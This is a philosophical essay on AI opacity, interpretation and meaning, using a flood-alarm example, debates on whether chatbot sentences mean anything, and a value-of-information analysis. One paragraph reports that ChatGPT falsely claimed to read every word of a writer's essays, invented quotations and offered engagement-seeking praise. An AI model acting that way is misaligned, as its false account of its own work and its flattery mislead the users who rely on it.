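# Does AI Output Need a Human Who Understands It? Meaning, Checking and Reliance on Opaque Systems

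## What does it mean to interpret an AI output, and what makes a system opaque?

AI systems now produce forecasts, designs, computer code and mathematical proofs that no person has read in full or could explain. Philosophers of science have argued for about two decades over whether such output needs a human who understands it. The debate began with computer simulations that have too many steps for anyone to follow, a condition philosophers call *opacity*. Much of the disagreement arises because "understand" covers at least four kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others.

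An imaginary river town has a flood alarm that relies on a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The network forecasts the river's flow from precipitation, temperature, radiation, soil and elevation, as described in *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping* (Gauch, 2026), a set of slides on Google's flood forecasting. When the forecast passes a threshold, phones in the town show a warning that the river will cover the old bridge by Thursday morning. *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Google makes AI flood forecasts in 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live.

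A resident who reads the warning and moves her car has *content understanding*. She knows what the message means and what to do about it, even if she knows nothing about hydrology or computer science.

*Process understanding* is knowing how the network got from last week's weather to Thursday's warning. Researchers have had some of it for years. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) examined a network that predicts river discharge and carries information forward in time in "memory cells". It compared those cells with the state of the landscape and found that some rose and fell with snow or soil moisture. It then traced which inputs changed one of the snow-tracking cells and found a pattern close to the one expected from hydrological theory. These findings provide process understanding of some cells, but not of the whole network.

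A hydrologist who has never seen the network may know why the flood is coming, for example because warm rain is falling on deep snow and the ground is already saturated. This is *explanatory understanding* of the river. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, similarly distinguish explanations of the process from explanations of the phenomenon. They also report an argument by Srećković and colleagues that the two are connected, because a network searches for correlations, and if nobody can extract them, nobody can design experiments to show which ones are causes. The loss is probably small for floods, since hydrologists have their own theory of rivers, but it could be large in a field without such a theory.

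The mayor may have none of this and still have *reliability knowledge*, which is knowing how often, and in which conditions, a system's outputs are right. "How often" can be measured in two ways, and *AIFL* (2026), which presents a neural network for forecasting rivers worldwide, uses both. Precision is the share of flood forecasts that were correct. The probability of detection is the share of floods that were correctly forecast. An alarm that sounded only for the largest flood in a century could have perfect precision and still miss every other flood.

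The conditions under which a system has succeeded matter as much as the number of successes. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and did well on its tests, but lost its accuracy when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. A record also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* announces urban flash-flood forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, and Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* describes the model behind them as separate from the one for rivers. A mayor's ten years of experience with the river warnings therefore doesn't show whether the flash-flood forecasts are reliable.

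### Why nobody can simply read a trained network

Neural networks make process understanding hard, even though anyone who has the model's file can print every number in it. The network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, puts the sum through a fixed curve and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the forecasts fit the records. A patient engineer could follow one night's forecast through all of these sums, but she would end up with a very long calculation and no account of why it works. No line in the file is about snow. Buijsman and Durán point out that such models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, and that they typically have millions of weights, with trillions in the largest. A weight of 0.37 has no meaning alone,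 because its effect depends on all the others. This is why the hydrologists had to look for their snow cell by correlation. Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that people know the learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights, but not the learned algorithm, which the adjusted weights carry out.

Newer systems are still opaque. Large language models are networks trained on text, and they produce most of today's AI-written prose and code. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, writes that neither their users nor their engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards.

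### Opaque to whom?

Most of this literature starts from a definition that is older than these systems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

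Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. The flood network can be opaque to the mayor and less so to the people who built it, and it was more opaque to the hydrologists before they studied the memory cells than after. Essential opacity doesn't decrease with time or effort. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Creel disagrees about the speed, and she seems to be right. Even a trivial calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone can go through the logs the next day. The obstacle is size, because checking every step of a long enough program would take more than a lifetime.

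A reader of Schliesser's post objected that a relational definition might make cars, refrigerators and X-ray machines opaque too, since most people have no idea how they work. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader argued that it depends on whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause of a failure, not on whether laypeople understand the machine. Both replies imply that calling a system opaque is incomplete without specifying to whom.

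Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a harder problem in the phrase "epistemically relevant element". If we divide a computation into a few big steps, a scientist may well know them all, and if we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, nothing counts as opaque. Relevance can't depend on the agent's interests, because then a process would be transparent to anyone who didn't care about it. Durán and Formanek (2018) had already offered a revised definition, on which a process is opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps of the justification for its output. Beisbart grants that this avoids the dilemma but thinks it too narrow, since people who call a simulation opaque usually mean more than that they can't check its sums by hand. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand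 why its outcomes arise.

Opacity is best understood as a relation between a system and a person who doesn't know the steps that matter to how it produces its outputs. This allows for degrees of opacity, which fits the flood case. The engineer on duty needs to know whether the warning came from the rain or from a broken sensor, but she doesn't need to know each multiplication.

An account of opacity has to include a person, because somebody has to be ignorant of something. Not everyone accepts this. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of any agent. He may well be right, but that is a claim about what causes the ignorance.

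### Kinds of opacity

Opacity has different causes, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) names three. The first is secrecy, as when the company that runs the flood network keeps its workings private. The second is a lack of technical skill, as when the company publishes everything but the mayor can't read it. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself, which keep even skilled readers from understanding the system. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a hired expert makes up for missing skill, but neither helps much with scale. Schliesser remarks in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* that Burrell never defines opacity as such, and that opacity from scale is a variant of what Humphreys had in mind.

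Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and distinguishes three levels of transparency that even a competent expert might lack. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Creel argues that each can occur without the others, and her cases support this. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. Cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not known about, even though the algorithm was well understood. Neural networks are roughly the reverse case, because an engineer can see how each neuron feeds the next, at least in a small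 one, and still not know what procedure the whole network has learned. If a frozen river gauge sent the flood network a false reading on Tuesday, the town needs run transparency, which an engineer could have without knowing what the weights do.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who doesn't know how a system reached its output and whether they could find out. Opacity is *shallow* when the people affected don't know but the institution that runs the system could find out, as when a bank says only "the system has decided". Müller treats this kind as a matter of power. Opacity is *standard*, or "black box", when the experts don't know either, and *deep* when even the best expert could not possibly know.

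Deep opacity sounds like Humphreys' essential opacity, but Müller bases it more on what the future may bring than on the limits of the human mind. He writes about privacy, and asks, for example, whether a dataset is truly anonymous. Nobody can settle that permanently, because the answer depends on methods not yet invented and on other datasets that may later be combined with this one. If the flood service logged the location of every phone it warned, no analyst could promise what that log would never reveal about the people in it. Müller's distinction between standard and deep opacity is less sharp than the labels suggest, since he also says that standard opacity concerns what experts can know "even after research".

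### Interpreting an output and interpreting a model

"Interpretation" also has two meanings. In one, to interpret an output is to work out what it implies about the world. Beisbart, writing about simulations, distinguishes the output, the outcome and the result. He uses "output" more narrowly than most people do, for the bare data, which for the flood network is a number such as 1,900. The outcome is that number read as a description of the river in the model: a flow of 1,900 cubic metres per second at the old bridge on Thursday. The result is what people then conclude about the actual river. Someone who mistakes the unit gets the outcome wrong, while someone who forgets that the model doesn't account for the new dam can read the outcome correctly and still draw the wrong result from it. Interpreting an output in this sense doesn't require looking inside the network.

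AI researchers usually use "interpretability" to mean working out how a model computes. One can explain a single output or the whole model, and Creel insists that neither explanation can substitute for the other. A program may have one path that is easy to trace, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else. An engineer might show convincingly that a network issued Thursday's flood warning because of rainfall in the upper valley, yet have no idea what the same network would do in a spring thaw.

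### Four claims in one question

The question whether AI output needs a human who understands it runs together four claims:

1. Without a mind that comprehends it, an output has no meaning.
2. Without such a mind, it has no use.
3. Without such a mind, nobody is justified in relying on it.
4. Without such a mind, it has no intellectual worth.

Whether an output means anything, whether it is useful, and whether anyone is justified in relying on it are logically separate questions, though people confuse them. Suppose a town connects its flood-warning network to a floodgate, and the gate closes at three in the morning while everyone is asleep. Someone who holds that signals get their meaning only from minds can say that this signal meant nothing and still agree that the gate kept the water out. Now suppose the town installed the alarm without testing it, and its first warning happened to be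 right. The warning was useful, but people may not have been justified in acting on it.

Whether people should rely on an output is a separate question from whether it has intellectual worth. A flood alarm with a long and excellent record might give a town good reason to evacuate while teaching hydrologists nothing about rivers. A flawed proof might contain an idea that mathematicians work on for years, even though nobody should rely on its conclusion. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discusses remarks in which the mathematician Terence Tao has something like intellectual worth in mind. AI can take mathematicians straight to an answer, as if by helicopter, but Tao values what they learn by getting there on foot.

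Each claim also leaves open what the mind must understand. The natural candidate is content understanding for the claim about meaning, and explanatory understanding for the claim about intellectual worth. For reliance, the answer is contested. People who say that nobody should trust a black box are asking for process understanding, while their opponents think that reliability knowledge is enough. All four claims also leave open whether the mind has to be the resident's, the engineer's, or that of anyone who might one day look.

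## Does an output have meaning before anyone reads it?

Suppose an automated test sends a chatbot the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The chatbot answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and another program saves the answer to a log that nobody ever opens. Stone and Stojnić (2026) take the Madrid sentence from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever and use it in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* to ask whether chatbots produce English or only strings of letters that look like it. The question is harder when the log goes unread, because nobody has content understanding of the sentence.

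The claim that meaning needs a mind can refer to the author's mind or the reader's. If words get their meaning from the mind that produces them, and chatbots have no minds, then a chatbot's sentence in an unopened log has no meaning, and reading it wouldn't give it one. If readers supply the meaning, the sentence has none until an engineer reads it.

### Why words might need an author

The case for the author goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose article *Meaning* (1957) explained what speakers mean in terms of the effect they intend to have on an audience. A man who tells his neighbour that the bridge has flooded wants her to believe it, and to do so partly because she recognises that he wants her to. If he only left his soaked boots where she would see them, he would give her evidence of a flood without telling her anything. Grice hoped to then explain what words mean in terms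 of what speakers mean when they use them.

Later philosophers gave intentions an even larger role, as Stone and Stojnić recount. English has two words spelled "racket." The one for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while the one for a noise began as an imitation of the sound. David Kaplan held that a speaker's intention determines which of the two they have used, and also what "that" refers to in "That goes back there." If he is right about both, then without a speaker's intentions we can't say what an utterance is about, or even which words it contains.

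Thought experiments about accidents seem to support this. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose wandering path in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (2025), Krzanowski takes the example to show that an observer imposes the likeness, since the ant didn't draw anybody. In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a wave that leaves a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. They argued that if we believe nobody meant the marks, we should stop regarding them as a poem or even as words, because they only resemble words.

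The ant and the wave show that marks need more than the right shape to have meaning. It is less clear that they need an author's intention. The marks on the beach match an English poem by coincidence, whereas the chatbot produced "Madrid" because its developers trained it on text by people who were writing about Madrid. That connection might be enough to distinguish the log from the marks on the beach, whether or not anyone intended a meaning.

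Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) imagines a case that resembles a chatbot. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected these words with bears or sticks. This prediction about text-trained systems has held up poorly, since chatbots now give usable answers to such questions. But Bender and Koller mainly argue that a system can't learn what words mean from their form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) distinguishes this from the question of whether the system's words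 refer to anything. For example, an octopus that knows nothing about coconuts might still send a message about them.

John Searle's Chinese room argument also supports fewer conclusions about outputs than people often suppose. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one batch with another. By following the rules he sends out suitable answers, though he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never sufficient for *intentionality*, the property thoughts have of being about something. That conclusion concerns the man in the room and computers. The people outside can read the Chinese sentences they receive, and the argument doesn't imply that those sentences are meaningless. Krzanowski, who largely sides with Searle, adds that Searle always stressed the public and conventional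 side of language.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an expression has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that large language models can't plausibly have intentions of that kind. On this view, the sentence in the log has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, although it would be true on the reading her listeners naturally give it. So her intention has fixed what "bat" means, even though all the other evidence points to the sports equipment.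 Pronouns depend on intention in the same way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and only the speaker's intention seems able to settle which. Even "tall" has this problem, because a boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old and short for a human being.

A more general argument is meant to cover even a sentence like "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which has no pronouns and no obvious ambiguity. Marks have no meaning in themselves, and there are infinitely many possible languages in which the same letters would mean something else. Conventions narrow these down, but something still has to connect a particular use with a particular set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and possibly about a car in British English, so we need Sita's intention to know which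 English she is speaking. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require this intention to be a conscious thought. It can be *implicit*, which means that the speaker's concept of a thing explains why she uses the word.

To support their second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe how language models work. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens and gives each a number. It chooses the pieces by frequency, so they often don't match the smallest units of meaning. The model then calculates with lists of numbers called vectors. Engineers use the same kind of model for proteins and brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in it could register whether its vectors stand for words or amino acids. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to follow which.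 A New Yorker who explains how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU remembers a subway line and wants to tell you about it, whereas a language model calculates probabilities for the next token and picks one, partly at random.

Stone and Stojnić explain that earlier models gave each word a single fixed vector, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, computes a new one for each occurrence from the words around it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, but that is true only of the vector with which processing starts. Training moves the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" away from those for "racket" near "din" and "banging", and there is good evidence that the resulting vectors distinguish quite fine shades of meaning. These vectors don't amount to an intention, but they remove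 one reason for thinking that nothing inside the model could settle which "bat" it has produced. The complaint about tokens is also weaker than it looks, because human listeners must also divide up a continuous stream of sound. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound exactly alike.

Some philosophers and computer scientists answer the meaninglessness argument by locating meaning in the relations among words. On this view, meaning *and* by "and" is just reasoning from two claims to their combination, and from the combination back to each claim. Language models can do that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical component called an AND gate has the same pattern, since it outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and it might be controlling a lamp. They argue that the pattern counts as reasoning only if the things it connects are already claims. This is a good reply, and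 the relational view would have had trouble with "Madrid" in any case, because the name has to refer to an actual city.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen think that names refer to cities and people because of the history of their use. Suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it falsely credited him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants at a picnic left the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. Luke's sentence is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, person by person, to Peano himself. He has no experience or knowledge of Peano that could account for the difference.

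*Externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's best-known argument for it describes a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there who know no chemistry have the same beliefs about their "water" as we once had about ours, but their word still refers to their liquid and ours to H₂O.

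Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that training only on strings doesn't prevent a language model's words from referring, because the strings come with a history. "Madrid" in the log refers to the city if the model belongs, in the relevant sense, to a community that uses the name for it, though they admit they can't prove that it belongs to one. They also allow that a speaker may need a thin intention to use a word as others use it. They leave open whether a model could have one, but warn against setting a higher standard for machines than for small children. In their last example, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact, and has learned to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most of us would agree that his words refer to a world he has never encountered. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so his case shows only that isolation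 doesn't prevent reference, and leaves open whether the lack of a mind does.

Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model with no intentions therefore can't defer to anyone.

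In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever tried to explain meaning without the intention. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report their proposal, a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training. Most of a model's training information under "Madrid" comes from the Spanish capital, so "Madrid" in the log denotes the right city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the dominant source for the name, a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The same problem arises with Madrid, Iowa. The objection is fair to the principle as stated, but it again assumes one vector per name. A version that used the surrounding words to pick out the relevant part of the causal history would avoid the worst of these errors.

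Cappelen and Dever have since gone much further, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this leaves unclear what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given what we know about how it works. The thesis is also a demanding way to show that one sentence about Madrid has meaning, since we would have to settle whether a chatbot wants anything before we could say that the sentence was true.

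Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a model's outputs can derive their meaning from the texts it learned from, roughly as a photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, but they deny that a language model preserves meaning. Their thought experiment involves a language with the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they infer that meaning makes no difference to the model.

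They seem to be right about the model, but it doesn't follow that the outputs are meaningless. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, two internally identical speakers use the same word for different things because their words have different histories. An externalist should likewise expect the two models to write identical sentences that mean different things.

### When words and intentions come apart

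Stone and Stojnić reject the premise that Hattiangadi and Schoubye share with Grice's followers, even for human speakers. Someone in a trivia contest who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and loses the point. The word meant rats even though he never intended to use it. In another example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse that "she" should have her medication in two hours. The patients have swapped rooms and the doctor's watch has stopped. The nurse gives the drug to the wrong woman at the wrong time, and can rightly claim to have followed instructions. If meaning had to match intention closely, the doctor would have given no instructions, which neither the doctor nor the nurse would accept.

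Stone and Stojnić appeal to the process that selects words instead of to intention. Psychologists describe speech as a series of fast, unconscious steps. The idea of a dog activates the stored word "dog", along with related words such as "cat" and "bone", and the most active word is selected. Sometimes this is the wrong one, as when people say "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". On their account, the speaker has used whichever word was selected. Its history, back to its first coining, determines which word it is, and its conventional meaning comes with it. Unlike the wave, a chatbot also selects items that it acquired from people's use of them, so its words carry their ordinary meanings. Stone and Stojnić compare it with a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves although the program has no intention of following the rules. The aardvark's owner, however, has coined a new word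 that merely sounds like the emperor's name.

This gives the same verdict as Hattiangadi and Schoubye on Sita and her bat, because Sita selected the word for the animal. So the bat case, which looked like the clearest evidence for intentions, doesn't favour either side. The slips don't settle the matter either. The speakers all have plenty of intentions, some of which they fail to carry out, and a defender of Grice could say that only someone who was trying to say something can make a slip. But the slips do show that a word can have its meaning on an occasion when nobody intended that word. Once we grant that, those who think there must still be an intention in the background have to show why.

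Pronouns are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić. They argue that rules of language, not intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. Their evidence is that some pronouns can't refer to the person the speaker obviously meant. People who hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" take the speaker to have called Reagan "her" by mistake, although Thatcher would make better sense. When a sentence has two acceptable readings, they say it has two underlying forms, each of which fixes the reference. But then something has to determine which form a chatbot has produced when it writes about Maya, Sita and the red glasses. For a person, that could be a fact about the language system in her brain, but for a chatbot it would have to be a fact about the network, and nobody has shown that there always is one. So the meaning of some chatbot sentences may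 be indeterminate.

The sentence in the log isn't one of them. It has no pronoun, the model learned the words from a community that uses them to name a city and a country, and its choice of them depended on that use. The argument that the sentence is meaningless relies on a requirement that human slips of the tongue already give us reason to doubt. Externalists and Stone and Stojnić have the better case, and if they are right, the sentence was meaningful and true when the program saved it.

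### Does the reader have to exist?

On the views discussed so far, opening the log doesn't change whether the sentence has a literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that it has none, even after someone reads it, while their opponents hold that it already has one before anyone does. Reading would make a difference only if the reader contributed the meaning.

Searle's later work seems to give an observer that role. In the Chinese room argument, he held that symbols in a computer don't produce meaning. He later questioned whether the computer has symbols at all, as *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains. A physicist who examined the disk that stores the log would find physical states and no letters. Those states count as letters only because somebody treats them as letters. Preston quotes Searle's description of syntax as "essentially an observer-relative notion".

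If that's correct, a disk in a universe without observers contains no sentence about Madrid. But the disk in our example exists in a world with observers. A banknote is money only because people treat such notes as money, and it is still money after it slips behind a sofa and everyone forgets it. Similarly, engineers agreed long ago which patterns of bits stand for which letters. The log uses their code, so it contains the letter M even when nobody is looking.

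Others bring in the reader for reasons more to do with language. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, holds that words have meaning only through their use in a context. A model handles *co-text*, the words around a word, while people supply the wider context. Videla, in *Echoes of Intelligence*, applies the work of the semiotician Umberto Eco, who called a text a lazy mechanism that depends on what its recipient adds. For example, a sign in the London Underground reads "Dogs must be carried on the escalator". Passengers have to work out that it refers to this escalator, now, and applies only if they have a dog with them.

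All of that is true and shows how much readers do, but it doesn't show that they create the meaning. A passenger who went off to look for a dog would have misread the sign, and he could only misread it if it already meant something else. Krzanowski's thought experiment has the same difficulty. He describes a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean, and concludes that consciousness isn't enough for understanding, which seems right. He then adds that an outside interpreter imposes the meaning of the copy. But Egyptologists can get a hieroglyph wrong. For well over a thousand years nobody could read the script, and when Champollion deciphered it in the 1820s, he discovered what the inscriptions already meant.

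The view that text needs a reader is most persuasive for text that makes no sense. *Writing That is Language Now?* (Feucht, 2025) describes how Feucht in 2020 read a mix of unlabelled documents on cannabis legalisation, about 118 of them AI-generated and the rest written by humans. Feucht reread some sentences repeatedly in search of a point, and was relieved to decide that GPT-2, an early language model, must have written them. In an essay the next year, Feucht concluded that such text is "not language yet" and becomes language when a human can read it and extract a meaning. The 2025 post returns to this idea after two reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gave a nonsensical AI-generated paper 8 out of 10 before a third reviewer flagged it.

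These failures differ from the unread log. Feucht's documents had readers, who found nothing coherent in them, whereas anyone who knows English could read the sentence about Madrid. By Feucht's wording, that sentence was language from the start, because a human was *able* to read it as soon as it existed.

Searle at one point described computation as relative to some actual or possible consciousness. As a compromise, one could similarly say that an output is meaningful if someone could read it, whether or not anyone does, but this would count too many things as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that any string can be understood in line with some possible language, and the ant's trail has possible readers too. To include the log and exclude the ant's trail, we would have to count only readers who apply the conventions of the language the string came from. But then the string's history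 would determine whether it has meaning, and the possible reader would be unnecessary.

Ruth Millikan holds that a sign's content depends partly on how its *consumers* use it, but her theory doesn't require anyone to read a particular sentence for it to have meaning. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving in response to it has helped beavers only when there was danger. The consumers don't need a concept of meaning, or much of a mind. A slap that no beaver hears is still a danger signal, because this kind of signal got its function from its past successes.

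On this account, human words have survived because they did something for the people who used them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that theories of this kind, which rely on a word's history of reproduction, can count the outputs of language models as meaningful without any communicative intentions. The paper grants that it is somewhat plausible that such intentions are necessary. It is also uncertain whether a network reproduces words in the sense that Millikan's theory needs. If it does, the sentence in the log gets its function from generations of speakers and hearers with minds, and no further mind is needed.

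### Meaning and usefulness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the usefulness of language models unquestionable, and their theory allows for it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. She assumes that "bat" stands for the animal, because only that reading makes the answer relevant and likely to teach her something. In effect she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she gets *ersatz meaning*, and they think that people can gain real knowledge from it. An engineer who didn't know the capital of Spain could learn it from the log in this way. But if nobody asserted anything, she can't have learned it by being told, and they leave open what justifies her belief instead.

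The theory doesn't prevent anyone from finding mistakes either. If the log contained a sentence naming Barcelona as the capital, Stone and Stojnić could call it false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call it false on its most natural interpretation. Stone and Stojnić rightly find this rephrasing cumbersome, but two auditors who disagreed about the philosophy would count the same number of errors.

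Meaning also does not make an output useful. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays, and it attributed quotations to them that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić count all of this as meaningful English, so they can call it false. They think even accurate praise would have been manipulative, because the system seems geared toward keeping people talking to it.

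People who think that readers supply the meaning can still call an unread output useful. For example, the floodgate closed while the town slept. The test program may also have confirmed that the chatbot was working by comparing the chatbot's answer with the right one at two in the morning.

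## Can an output be useful if no person ever understands it?

The floodgate in the earlier example kept the water out while the whole town slept. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to put a number on that kind of usefulness. The *value of information* of a signal is the expected utility of the best action chosen after seeing the signal, minus the expected utility of the best action chosen without it:

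Value of S = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | S) ] − maxₐ E(U(a))

Here S is the signal, a is an action such as closing the gate, and U(a) is how well things turn out after that action. E is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The formula has no term for whether anyone understands the signal. A signal that would never change what anyone does has a value of zero, however interesting it is. A free signal can't have a negative value for someone who uses it correctly, because she can always ignore it.

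### The flood alarm in numbers

Suppose that on any day in the wet season the town has a 10% chance of a flood. A flood costs $100,000. Putting up barriers for the day costs $20,000 and prevents all the damage. Without a forecast, the town does best to put up no barriers, because it then loses an average of $10,000 a day, while barriers would cost $20,000 a day.

Now the town gets an alarm that catches 90% of floods and also sounds on 10% of dry days. It sounds on 18% of all days, and half of those alarms are false. The town is still better off acting on every alarm, because a 50% chance of losing 100 is worse than paying 20. When the alarm is silent, the chance of a flood is only about 1.2%, so the town doesn't need to put up the barriers. The average daily cost falls from 10 to 4.6, so the alarm is worth 5.4 a day. A perfect alarm would be worth 8, because the town would still pay for barriers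 on flood days.

| What the town does | Barriers | Flood damage | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never puts up barriers | 0 | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Always puts up barriers | 100% × 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Follows the alarm | 18% × 20 | 1% × 100 | 4.6 |
| Reads the alarm backwards | 82% × 20 | 9% × 100 | 25.4 |
| Follows it after false alarms rise to 60% of dry days | 63% × 20 | 1% × 100 | 13.6 |

The mayor can get the whole benefit without knowing anything about the network, but she can easily lose it in two ways. One is to take silence for the warning and the siren for the all-clear. The town then pays 25.4 a day, more than it would with no alarm or even with barriers put up every day. The alarm still carries exactly as much information as before, but the mayor lacks content understanding.

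She can also read the alarm correctly and still lose money. Suppose a worn sensor makes the alarm sound on 60% of dry days and nobody notices. Only one alarm in seven now comes before a flood, and the town pays 13.6 a day if she obeys it. If the mayor knew, she would ignore the alarm and go back to paying 10. With these costs, the alarm isn't worth obeying if it sounds on more than 40% of dry days. To know whether it does, she needs reliability knowledge, which a clerk could supply within a few weeks by recording alarms and floods.

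If the mayor learned how every memory cell in the network worked but made the same decisions, the town would still pay 4.6. But if the engineer on duty could trace half of the false alarms to faulty sensors and cancel them in time, the cost would fall to 3.7. Process understanding can therefore be worth paying for, and its value is calculated with the same formula as that of any other information, but the alarm was already worth 5.4 without it.

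The necessary knowledge also doesn't have to be in anyone's head when the alarm sounds. If an engineer connects the alarm to the floodgate, the wiring replaces content understanding, and a counter that disconnects the alarm after too many false alarms replaces reliability knowledge. If the engineer connected the wires the wrong way round, the system would repeat the mayor's mistake every night.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

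In an AI system called AlphaEvolve, language models write programs and other software scores them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that Google had used one of these programs for more than a year to help assign jobs to machines in its data centres. The company says this program continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

The program packs jobs onto machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processing capacity is idle. For each machine that could take a job, the program calculates the shares of the free processing capacity and free memory that the job would use. It adds the two shares, then adds the first divided by the second and the second divided by the first. Machines with lower totals rank higher. If a job would use 10% of the free amount of each resource on a machine, the total is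 2.2. If it would use 50% of the free processing capacity and 10% of the free memory, the total is 5.8. The sum of the two ratios is smallest when the shares are equal, so the rule steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave much of the other idle.

No person wrote this rule, and nobody understands how the language models arrived at it, but anyone who can do fractions can follow it. It is a useful output of an opaque process, which is different from a useful output that nobody understands.

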